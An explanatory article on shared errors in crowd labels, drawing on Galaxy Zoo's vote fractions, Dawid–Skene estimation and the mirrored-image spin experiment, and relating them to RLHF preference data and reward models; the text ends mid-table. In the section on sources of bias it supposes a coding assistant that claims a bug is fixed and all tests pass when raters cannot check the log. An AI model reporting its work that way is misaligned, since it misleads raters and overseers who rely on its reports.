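# Correcting shared errors in crowd labels: what citizen science offers human feedback for AI

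## How crowd labels and human feedback are collected

Citizen science is research in which members of the public do part of the work, often by labelling data that scientists have no time to go through themselves. Online, a volunteer usually sees an image, answers a question about it and moves on to the next one. The scientists then combine many volunteers' separate answers about the same image into one crowd label. Galaxy Zoo, where the public has sorted galaxies by shape since July 2007, is the longest-running project on Zooniverse, a platform that hosts many such projects. By July 2026 Zooniverse had collected one billion classifications, according to NASA (2026).

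Companies that build AI chatbots collect human judgements in much the same way. They show a person two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use many of these choices in training. A few projects combine the two practices. *Playing the Data* describes two citizen science games, Borderlands Science and Project Discovery, whose millions of players have labelled biological data that researchers then use to train AI models.

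All of this relies on individual mistakes cancelling out across many people. Some mistakes do not cancel, because nearly everyone makes them in the same direction. Astronomers began looking for such errors in Galaxy Zoo within months of its launch and have had some success correcting them.

### From a galaxy image to a vote fraction

The first Galaxy Zoo took 893,212 objects from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which had photographed a large part of the northern sky. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe what a newcomer did. After a short tutorial came 15 test galaxies that the team had already classified, and anyone who got more than 11 right could start. The team kept the bar low on purpose, to attract as many people as possible. From then on the website showed a colour image of one galaxy, picked at random, next to six buttons:

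- elliptical galaxy (a smooth, rounded glow without arms)
- clockwise spiral
- anticlockwise spiral
- other spiral, for example one seen edge-on
- merger (two galaxies colliding)
- star or don't know

One click recorded a user's vote and brought up the next galaxy. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that 85,276 users had cast more than 36 million votes by late November 2007. After the team removed repeat votes by the same person, about 39 votes remained for each galaxy.

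The vote fraction is the share of people who gave a particular answer. If 30 of 39 people call a galaxy elliptical, its elliptical vote fraction is 0.77, just below the 0.8 required for the project's "clean" sample.

A second version, launched in 2009, replaced the six buttons with a tree of questions. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) lists 11 questions with 37 possible answers in total, and galaxies in the main sample received a median of 44 classifications each. The first question asks whether the galaxy is smooth, has features or a disk, or is a star or artifact. Someone who answers "smooth" is then asked how round it is. Someone who answers "features or disk" is asked whether the disk is edge-on, and only people who say no are asked about a central bar and spiral arms.

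This changes what a vote fraction means. For each question it is

$$f_r = \frac{n_r}{n_t},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of votes for one answer and $n_t$ the number of people who answered that question. Suppose 40 volunteers look at a galaxy, 30 choose "features or disk", 25 of those say it is not edge-on, and 20 of the 25 see spiral arms. The spiral vote fraction is 20/25, or 0.80, although only half of the 40 ever reported arms. The ten who said "smooth" or "star" never got the question. A mistake at the top of the tree therefore does damage further down, because it removes exactly the people who missed the features.

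More recent projects combine volunteers with a machine-learning model. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that ran from October 2022 to May 2023. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. For the remaining 30,676, the team added Zoobot, a neural network that learns from volunteers' votes to predict the vote fractions for a new image. An image left the queue as soon as Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would choose "features or disk". The average fell to 14 votes per image, and 528 images left the queue before any volunteer had seen them. Some astronomers now use these predictions in their research. *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters, sorted its galaxies by the vote fractions Zoobot predicted volunteers would give. Such labels estimate how a crowd would have voted, and presumably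 include the crowd's errors.

### From two answers to a reward model

The basic unit of human feedback for AI is the preference pair, which consists of two AI answers to the same request and a rater's choice of the better one. A rater here is someone a company pays or asks to judge AI output, as distinct from a volunteer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes the usual interfaces. A rater chats with a model, receives two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale of perhaps five or eight steps, which developers mostly reduce to a win or loss before training. Chat products also sometimes show ordinary users two replies. The winning reply is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

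To turn such choices into something a training algorithm can use, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that choices are a noisy reflection of the scores. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The chance that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same, so a score has no meaning on its own.

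The reward model is the network that learns these scores. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for a request and its answer. They then adjust the network so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected, by minimising

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the network puts the chosen answer two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13; if it puts it two points behind, the penalty is 2.13. After fitting, the reward model can score answers that no person has looked at. Developers use it to pick the best of several drafts, or they run reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scores well.

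A preference pair often has only one rater's choice, while a galaxy has about forty votes. The reward model combines these choices across many pairs that have something in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the score therefore represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were actually using. Suppose that raters, faced with two equally good answers, pick the longer one 73% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the longer answer one point ahead. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would measure that gap more precisely but would not reduce it.

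Human choices are only part of the feedback that developers use in 2026. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. AI judges therefore do much of the comparing. They also grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. Large laboratories still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. Developers also use human labels to train some AI judges and check others, so an error that human raters share can reach a model that no rater scored directly.

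### Noise and shared bias

Suppose forty people measure the same table with the same tape measure. Their readings differ slightly because one person squints and another lets the tape sag. These differences are noise, and averaging the readings reduces their effect. If a typical error is half a centimetre, the average of forty readings will be off by about 0.08 cm, and four times as many people would halve that error.

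Now suppose the tape has lost its first centimetre. Every reading comes out a centimetre too long, and so does the average, however many people take part. This is shared bias. With $b$ for the shared bias, $s$ for the typical size of an individual slip and $n$ for the number of people, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n},$$

and a bigger crowd reduces only the second term. Nor can any clever way of combining the forty numbers reveal the missing centimetre, since a slightly longer table and an intact tape would have produced the same numbers. A second tape reveals it at once.

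High agreement in Galaxy Zoo is open to the same doubt. Land and colleagues calculated that when 80% of 39 people agree on one of six buttons, the result lies at least ten standard deviations from what random clicking would give. This rules out only random clicking, and they noted that some systematic human error remained and was hard to quantify.

Giving more weight to "good" volunteers does not correct shared errors. The Galaxy Zoo team tried weighting each volunteer by their agreement with the others, recomputing the galaxy labels with those weights, and repeating both steps until the weights settled. This helps reduce the effect of careless clicking. But Lintott and colleagues warned that it favours the majority opinion and that people can agree on a wrong classification. Land's team added that it may penalise volunteers who look more carefully than average.

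Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges is the reverse. This may well be right as a comparison between the two sources, but it puts no number on the human bias, which could still be a worry for AI. Lambert also warns in the same book of several habits that distort preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words.

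Detecting errors that a crowd shares requires a reference from outside the labels. A reference is anything the labels can be tested against, such as a physical fact, a planted answer, a simulation or a better observation. Astronomers can often find one, but there is no obvious equivalent for judging whether advice is helpful.

### Three sources of shared bias

How to correct a shared error depends partly on how it arises. Sometimes people can't see the detail they need. A distant spiral galaxy looks small and faint, and its arms blur into a smooth glow, so volunteers call it elliptical. They are describing the image correctly. Pearson and colleagues point out that vote fractions reflect how a galaxy appears, not its true shape, which is why astronomers have tried to correct the votes for distance. Similarly, a coding assistant might report that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass.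 A rater who sees the report but not the test log can't tell whether the report is true, and neither can fifty raters looking at the same screen. Taking more care won't help them unless someone gets the log.

In other cases people can see the evidence but take it in unevenly. Two galaxies that look like neighbours may be unrelated and lie at very different distances. Willett and colleagues report that volunteers perceive a galaxy differently when it has an apparent companion, and that the closer the two appear, the more people vote "merger". Astronomers can identify the false pairs by redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance. The image doesn't show distance, so volunteers also lack some of the evidence in this case. The opening words of an AI answer can have a similar effect to the companion galaxy. Lambert uses the term "prefix bias" for cases where the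 beginning of an answer has an outsized effect on which answer people prefer. A mistake in the last paragraph is visible too, but a rater may already have decided before reaching it.

The interface can also bias the result even when nobody misjudges an image. The first Galaxy Zoo had three buttons for spirals and one for ellipticals. A galaxy that everyone recognised as a spiral could still miss the 80% mark because its votes were split over the direction of the arms. Counting the three buttons separately, Lintott and colleagues found 184,743 clean ellipticals and about 61,600 clean spirals, a ratio of three to one. Adding the three spiral buttons together left the number of ellipticals unchanged but raised the number of spirals to 97,848, a ratio of less than two to one.

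The labelling interface can also affect how people answer. In earlier versions of the question tree, "star or artifact" led straight to the next image, and a small group of volunteers pressed it repeatedly, perhaps to skip ahead. When Pearson's team added follow-up questions to that answer, they found no more cases of this. Survey researchers see a similar pattern in respondents who learn to say "no" because "yes" brings more questions. This is one of several parallels that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) draw in *Position* between surveys and the labelling of AI training data. They also cite an experiment on labelling tweets, in which people who answered about hate speech and offensive language on two separate screens reported more of both than people who answered on one.

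For AI answers, a preference scale with no middle option is a likely source of shared errors. A rater who finds two replies equally good must still pick one, perhaps by length or layout. The labels also depend on which items are shown and who rates them. Pearson's team showed volunteers only the brighter galaxies, about 47,000 out of some 350,000 candidates, because most of the fainter ones would have looked smooth. Paid raters following a company's instructions may prefer different answers from the people who use the product.

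In practice it can be hard to tell which of these is the cause. Galaxy Zoo volunteers reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals, and mirrored images showed that the excess came from the volunteers. Land and colleagues suggested that the human eye may pick out one direction more readily, or that the website's design may have led people to favour one button. They could not tell whether a volunteer had failed to see the direction or had clicked the wrong button by accident, so they corrected for the excess without settling its cause.

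## Theory: what labels alone can reveal

The Galaxy Zoo team used mirrored images to get evidence that the original votes did not contain, but many projects have only a record of who gave which answer to which item. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely how much such a record can reveal.

### Agreement and accuracy

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, studied labels for word meanings and concluded that high agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels. Yet organisers of labelling projects often judge quality by agreement, presuming that people who agree are right because there are many possible wrong answers and only one right one.

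Agreement alone is not enough to show that labels are correct, because two people who make the same mistake also agree. In one project to mark names in text, people tended to miss the same difficult names, which raised their agreement. Astronomers similarly found that high consensus about a galaxy in Galaxy Zoo was not associated with lower bias.

People can label accurately and still score low on the usual measures of agreement, because these measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most items belong to one category. Suppose 95% of images show galaxies and 5% show stars, and two people are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of the images. Two people giving the same mix of answers at random would agree on 76%, so the adjusted score is only about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement.

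### Correlated errors

The tape-measure example assumed that people's individual slips were independent. Often they are not. A shadow across one table may lead most people to read its length slightly too high, while poor light on the next leads them to read too low. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two people's errors across many items. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors then contains $n$ terms of size $s^2$, one per person, and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho s^2$, one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

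$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent people would produce. That number is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For 40 votes and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number of votes is 40/4.9, or about 8. A correlation of 0.1 is weak enough to escape notice in any one pair of people, yet it removes four-fifths of the information. Collecting 400 votes would raise the effective number only to 9.8, and no crowd can exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 here.

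Adding a constant shared bias $b$ gives an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\rho s^2+\frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. The first term comes from the missing centimetre, which is the same for every table. The second comes from errors that people share on any one table but that vary from table to table.

The missing centimetre does not affect the correlation, because calculating it involves subtracting each person's average error. If forty people use the same damaged tape and their other errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the effective sample size is 40, but their average is still a centimetre out. Researchers also cannot calculate $\rho$ from votes alone. Two people who always answer correctly have perfectly correlated votes and no errors, so researchers need some items with known answers to separate shared errors from shared accuracy.

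Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made this calculation for AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), using 1,133 preference pairs with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small models two styles of prompt each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right on 91–93% of a smaller set of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, and that panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any dataset.

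An effective sample size measures how much averaging helps, not how accurate a panel is. The majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93% of the time, while a mixed panel of eleven, with an effective size of 3.8, was right 92% of the time. The formula is also only approximate when some judges' errors vary more than others', as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

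Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that human raters who work under the same stressful conditions may make correlated errors because they drift towards the same kinds of answer. They also suggest that checks based on agreement would miss this drift. They propose a way to test the hypothesis but report no measured correlation.

Galaxy Zoo volunteers vote separately but see the same blurred image, so they can make the same errors. Land and colleagues took the votes to be uncorrelated and concluded that more votes would change the results only by noise. That is a reasonable prediction of how a larger crowd would vote, but a larger crowd could still share those errors.

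### The Dawid–Skene model

Simple averaging treats everyone alike, so working out who is reliable might give better results. The standard method for doing this comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records in which several doctors recorded different answers and nobody knew the true one.

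Their model gives every item a hidden true label. It gives every person an error table, which lists how often that person gives each possible answer for each true label. A volunteer's table might show that they call 95% of ellipticals smooth but also call 30% of spirals smooth. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_j(k,y)$ is the chance that person $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$, then

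$$P(\text{truth}=k \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k,y_j).$$

At the start neither the true labels nor the tables are available, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as its provisional label.
2. Compare each person's answers with these labels to fill in their error table, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
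4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two people answer "1" and a third answers "2". The first two say "1" for 75% and 65% of the items that really belong there, but also for 40% and 30% of those that do not. The third makes fewer mistakes, with a 10% chance of answering "2" when the truth is 1 and an 80% chance when the truth is 2. The two products are

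$$0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.10=0.00975,$$
$$0.8\times0.40\times0.30\times0.80=0.0768.$$

When these values are scaled to add up to one, category 1 has a probability of only 11%, even though it won the vote two to one. Answers from anyone who clicks at random don't affect the model's probabilities, because those answers are equally likely whatever the true category is.

The product in the formula is valid only if people's answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption, a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. The assumption fails when one kind of item misleads nearly everyone.

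### A crowd that misses small spirals

Suppose ten volunteers classify 100 galaxies: 40 ellipticals, 40 large spirals and 20 small spirals. Nine correctly classify 90% of the ellipticals and 90% of the large spirals, but call 90% of the small spirals smooth. The tenth looks more carefully and correctly classifies 95% of each kind.

The majority answer is "smooth" for the ellipticals and for nearly all the small spirals, so the model starts with 60 smooth galaxies and 40 spirals. It then fills in the error tables by comparing each volunteer's answers with these labels. The nine seem to be right 90% of the time, while the careful volunteer seems to label about a third of the smooth galaxies as spirals.

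| | Really correct | Correct according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 74% | 90% |
| The careful volunteer | 95% | 77% |

Now take a small spiral that eight of the nine call smooth, while the ninth and the careful volunteer call it spiral. The formula gives

$$\text{smooth: } 0.6\times0.9^8\times0.1\times0.35\approx 0.009,$$
$$\text{spiral: } 0.4\times0.1^8\times0.9\times0.95\approx 0.0000000034.$$

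The model therefore returns "smooth" with odds of more than two million to one. Further rounds change little because the labels and tables are already consistent.

A better starting point would not help. Even if the starting labels were correct for all 100 galaxies, the first round would favor smooth for this galaxy by about seven to one, and later rounds would increase those odds. The model has one error table per volunteer for all spirals, large and small, so under the correct labels it treats nine people's errors on the same 20 galaxies as a coincidence. Calling those galaxies smooth removes the coincidence, so the wrong labels fit the votes better than the right ones.

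Something like this happens with real votes. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that the majority of 20 volunteers gave the wrong answer for 23% of about 91,000 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo 2. In tests on samples of 1,000 galaxies, Dawid–Skene became less accurate when they increased the number of votes per galaxy beyond three.

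Kamar's team did better with a model whose error table depends on measured features of each galaxy, such as its size. In one run it reached 94% accuracy, compared with 76% for majority voting. But it needed correct answers for half of the galaxies to learn from, and the team tested it on the other half. Those answers were the catalogue's own corrected labels, and the correction had relied on three of the same features, so the model may have partly relearned the astronomers' formula. Still, the study shows that a modest change to the model can remove a shared error once reference labels are available. Projects can also create such labels themselves. One search for gravitational lenses planted lenses in its images and used them to estimate volunteers' error tables.

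Asking volunteers how confident they are does not solve the problem. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, constructed two yes-or-no questions that produce identical votes and confidence levels, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. No rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right.

Asking people to predict how others will vote, and then choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted, can help correct shared errors. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule chooses "no". Over 490 questions, this rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

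The same method might work for small spirals if some volunteers can see the arms and realise that most people will miss them, but it can't work if nobody can see the arms. It also needs an extra answer from each person, which existing sets of votes and preferences rarely include.

Prelec and colleagues also found a case where voting made a shared error worse. They asked art professionals whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, while the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

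### Weighting by agreement in practice

The Galaxy Zoo team tried agreement weights, a simpler method related to Dawid–Skene. Land and colleagues found no significant difference between weighted and unweighted results in the first catalogue, so any penalty for careful volunteers mattered little there. They kept the unweighted results because weighting makes each galaxy's label depend on votes about other galaxies, which would have complicated their later checks on subsets of the data.

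Unsurprisingly, weighting did little to reduce the excess of anticlockwise votes. Volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often, so there was no small biased group to down-weight.

Galaxy Zoo: Hubble, a later version with images of more distant galaxies, applied weights more sparingly. Willett, Galloway and colleagues (2016) ranked volunteers by consistency with others and gave the top 95% full weight. Below that, the weight fell smoothly to almost zero for the bottom 1%. This filtered out people who clicked at random or maliciously and had a minimal effect on the overall data. Most careful dissenters also kept full weight, since only volunteers who disagreed with others a great deal fell into the bottom 5%.

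Filtering raters can matter much more in judgements of AI output. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. We can't tell from the size of these changes whether the original or the filtered labels are closer to the truth.

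### Bias in preference data

The same difficulty has an exact form for preference pairs. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. Their version gives each rater $k$ a number $\theta_k$ for how much that rater favours some feature, for example length. With $\delta = 1$ for a long answer and $\delta = 0$ for a short one, the chance that rater $k$ prefers answer A to answer B is

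$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_A-r_B)+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)]}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a bonus for length. If both answers are long, or both short, the bonus cancels out.

If long answers are no better than short ones, three raters with length biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 will choose a long answer over an otherwise equal short one 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. The percentages are the same if long answers are better by one point and the raters' biases are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. All three raters overvalue length in the first case, but the middle one has no length bias in the second. These raters' comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, however many they make.

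Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding any amount $c$ to the score of every answer that has the feature and subtracting $c$ from every rater's bias doesn't change the probability of any choice. The data do determine the differences in bias between raters, provided that shared comparisons link all the raters, directly or through other raters, and that each link includes at least one pair of answers that differ in the feature. But the data can't determine the raters' common level of bias.

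Someone therefore has to name the feature and decide how much of the raters' liking for it counts as bias. Raters might like long answers for their length alone, or because those answers explain more. Ferrara's team describe this decision about what counts as bias as a normative choice. By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the model before preference training, which preserves any bias the model already had. Developers can instead set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often.

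Once someone has made that choice, the method can remove much of a shared bias. In one test, 60 simulated raters favoured answers signed with a woman's first name. The starting model used such names about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised that share to 96%, while BA-DPO produced 55% for a small model and 49% for a larger one.

The evidence from real raters is harder to interpret. Ferrara's team used 30,847 choices by 227 people, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens (words or parts of words), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because some of the longer answers were probably better.

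The method also does not correct for a feature that nobody has declared. When the simulated raters had two biases and the team declared only one, the trained model kept the other and part of the declared one. For human feedback this seems the more serious limit, since developers already know to look for length and formatting but may not think to look for subtler features.

### Finding outliers and groups

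Labels alone can, however, reveal a good deal about differences between raters. In the test with signed answers, BA-DPO's estimates of the simulated raters' individual biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher. Those estimates could help a company find unusual raters while it is still collecting data.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) look for such differences without naming any feature in advance. They record each person's choice on each pair as +1 or −1 and calculate how strongly every two people's choices vary together. If errors are independent, two people's choices vary together only to the extent that both track the same underlying preference. The strongest common pattern (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix) gives each person a weight. Reliable people get large weights, people who choose at random get weights near zero, and people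 who consistently want something else may get negative weights.

The team tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging the movements of a simulated robot. Weighted votes beat majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The gain was larger when members differed more in reliability.

The weights could also reveal a minority. Chhan and colleagues had 110 people in a crowd reward a hopping robot for moving forward and the other 40 reward it for jumping high. The weights fell into two clusters, which an automatic procedure separated without being told how many groups there were. When the researchers combined the votes within each group, the resulting labels had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority, measured against each group's own goal. Once further training had taught the robot to do both at once, the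 two groups agreed about its movements and the clusters disappeared.

These tests used simulated people who each judged every pair, whereas a real preference pair often has only one rater. Chhan's team also assumed that a majority shared the correct goal. If a few dozen careful volunteers could see the arms of small spirals, this method might well identify them as a group, but it would treat them as the mistaken minority. Someone would still have to check sharper images of the galaxies on which the two groups disagree.

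## Controlled experiment: mirrored galaxy images

Showing people a second version of an image can sometimes reveal a mistake that most of them share, which votes on the original alone cannot do. Flipping a picture of a spiral galaxy turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one and leaves its size, brightness and blur unchanged. The right answers for the two pictures must be opposite, so researchers can check for a shared bias without knowing the right answer for any particular galaxy. The Galaxy Zoo team used this method to test whether the excess of anticlockwise spirals in their first catalogue was real.

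### Too many anticlockwise spirals

Astronomers call a galaxy S-wise if its arms curve like the letter S and Z-wise if they curve like a Z. The arms nearly always trail behind the rotation, so an S-wise galaxy turns anticlockwise as seen from Earth and a Z-wise galaxy clockwise. Land and colleagues put the reliability of this inference at 96%. The same galaxy would look reversed if seen from behind. If the universe has no preferred direction, as standard cosmology assumes, a large sample should split about evenly between the two types.

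The volunteers' votes produced more S-wise spirals than Z-wise ones. The clean sample, in which more than 80% of votes agreed, contained 18,471 S-wise spirals and 17,100 Z-wise. If both directions were equally likely, the counts would typically differ by about 190, but they differed by 1,371. In the "superclean" sample, which required 95% agreement, the S-wise surplus rose from 8% to 15%, with 7,034 S-wise galaxies and 6,106 Z-wise.

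A real surplus would have been a major discovery, but Land's team had two reasons to doubt it. The surplus was about the same at every distance, although different physical processes dominate at different distances. S-wise also made up a slightly larger share of the raw spin votes (52.2%) than of the clean galaxies (51.9%), and without bias the two shares should match. Neither reason was conclusive, so the team ran an experiment.

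### Votes on mirrored copies

From 28 November 2007 the website showed altered copies of 91,303 objects. These were the whole superclean sample as it stood in early September, plus a random 5% of everything else. The team weighted the results so that the averages represented the full catalogue. Each object appeared in three versions: a monochrome copy in the original orientation, a copy flipped vertically and a copy flipped diagonally. By 5 January each image had votes from about 22 people. The two flipped versions gave nearly the same results, so the team combined them.

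Suppose that 52 of every 100 spirals really are S-wise. Then only 48 of their mirror images are S-wise, so accurate volunteers would report an S-wise surplus in the original images and an equal Z-wise surplus in the mirrored ones. If the true split is 50–50 but volunteers favour the S-wise button for some reason, they would report too many S-wise galaxies in both sets, because flipping an image doesn't change the volunteers' eyesight or the website.

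The team already had about 39 votes on each original image but could not use them for this comparison because volunteers' behaviour changed measurably from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a surge of visitors. If the December crowd clicked "S-wise" less often than the August crowd, comparing December's mirrored images with August's originals would make that change look like an effect of mirroring. The monochrome copies, which were not mirrored, provided votes from the same weeks as the mirrored images.

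These are the average shares of the vote that the two spin buttons received:

| | Unmirrored | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| S-wise | 6.032% | 5.942% |
| Z-wise | 5.525% | 5.646% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 0.507 | 0.296 |

S-wise came out ahead both times. Let $b$ be the part of the difference that comes from bias and $r$ the part that comes from the sky. Mirroring reverses only $r$, so

$$b + r = 0.507, \qquad b - r = 0.296.$$

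Half the sum of the two equations gives $b \approx 0.40$, and half their difference gives $r \approx 0.11$. Bias therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the unmirrored difference. Each of the four shares has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If those errors are independent, $b$ and $r$ also have standard errors of about 0.07, so the bias is more than five standard errors from zero and the real difference is about 1.5.

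The errors are not quite independent, because the same galaxies appear in both columns. If the sample happened to include a few too many S-wise galaxies, both columns would raise $r$. The true uncertainty in $r$ is probably larger, so 1.5 standard errors overstates the evidence for a real difference. An $r$ of 0.11 points would mean about 1.8% more S-wise than Z-wise galaxies. Land and colleagues' upper limit, at 95% confidence, works out at about 4% more.

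The control was flawed because the unmirrored copies were monochrome while the mirrored ones were in colour, as Longo (2009) pointed out in *Evidence for a Preferred Handedness of Spiral Galaxies*. The elliptical share of the vote fell from 56.0% on the monochrome copies to 55.0% on the mirrored ones, a change too large for chance. Colour is the likely reason, since flipping a picture should not make a galaxy look less elliptical. The colour difference probably had little effect on the spin test, because the two spin buttons together received 11.56% of the vote on one set and 11.59% on the other, but a cleaner design would have changed only the orientation.

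The team also tried a filter that removes the bias without estimating it. In a random part of the sample, 923 S-wise and 839 Z-wise galaxies met the clean standard when unmirrored. Among the mirrored images, 905 looked S-wise and 864 looked Z-wise. The team then kept only the galaxies that met the standard in both versions. Whichever way a galaxy really turns, it must reach 80% once on the S-wise button and once on the Z-wise button, so neither kind has an advantage. Exactly 739 of each remained. The tie is partly luck, because chance would typically produce a difference of about 38 galaxies, or 5%. The filter could easily have missed a real surplus of 1% or 2%.

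For the full catalogue, which had no mirrored votes, Land's team lowered the bar for Z-wise galaxies from 80% to 78%. This gave 18,467 Z-wise galaxies and 18,471 S-wise. They called the correction "rather crude", because the bias may vary with a galaxy's size, brightness and distance, and they warned against comparing the two counts within subsets of the data. Because the team chose the bar to make the totals equal, the equal totals are not evidence of balance. Astronomers can still test whether the balance differs between parts of the sky, and Land's team found no significant difference.

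### Which galaxies count as spirals

Land and colleagues doubted that the bias had put clean galaxies in the wrong class, because about 35 volunteers would have had to choose the same wrong button. They thought it more likely that S-wise galaxies passed the 80% threshold slightly more easily, which could produce a surplus of them even if no galaxy was given the wrong direction.

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced where the extra votes came from. For each of 458,012 Galaxy Zoo galaxies large enough to show arms, they found which direction got more votes and which of the other five answers was most popular. That other answer was nearly always "elliptical" or "edge-on", and almost never the opposite direction. Even when only a few people saw a direction, they agreed on which one it was.

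Suppose two equally faint spirals are mirror images of each other, and 40 people look at each. Seventeen people notice the arms of the S-wise galaxy and click "S-wise", while 15 notice the arms of the Z-wise galaxy and click "Z-wise". Everyone else clicks "elliptical". An astronomer who keeps galaxies whose combined share of S-wise and Z-wise votes is above 0.4 will keep the first (0.425) and drop the second (0.375), even though everyone who named a direction was right. This is a selection bias because it affects which galaxies enter the sample, whereas a direction bias would affect which way people say a galaxy turns.

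To find out which of the two was responsible, Hayes and colleagues replaced the volunteers at each step in turn. They used SpArcFiRe to determine direction. This program traces the arms in an image as arcs and takes a vote weighted by arc length. They also ran the mirror test on the program with 29,250 clear spirals, and its answer reversed, as it should, for all but five.

Replacing the volunteers' choice of spirals was harder, because the replacement had to favour neither direction. The team used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The inputs included each galaxy's colours and shape, and the number and length of its arms. The team removed any information that revealed the direction. For example, they kept how tightly the arms wind but dropped the plus or minus sign that shows which way they wind. They also left out several brightness measurements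 that earlier work had linked to direction.

Then they checked that the inputs did not reveal direction. They trained 45 forests to predict direction from these inputs, using 39,000 spirals split evenly between the two kinds, and the accuracy stayed close to 50%. After this check, they trained a forest on the same inputs to predict what share of volunteers would see a spiral of either direction. The training votes still favoured S-wise galaxies, but without information about direction the forest could only spread that advantage over both kinds.

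The table gives the results for galaxies whose combined spin vote, actual or predicted, was above 0.4. One σ is the typical difference that the same number of coin tosses would produce.

| Who chose the spirals | Who judged direction | S-wise | Z-wise | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 32,016 | 30,619 | 5.58σ |
| Volunteers | SpArcFiRe | 31,633 | 31,002 | 2.52σ |
| Direction-blind selector | Volunteers | 29,979 | 30,184 | 0.84σ (towards Z) |
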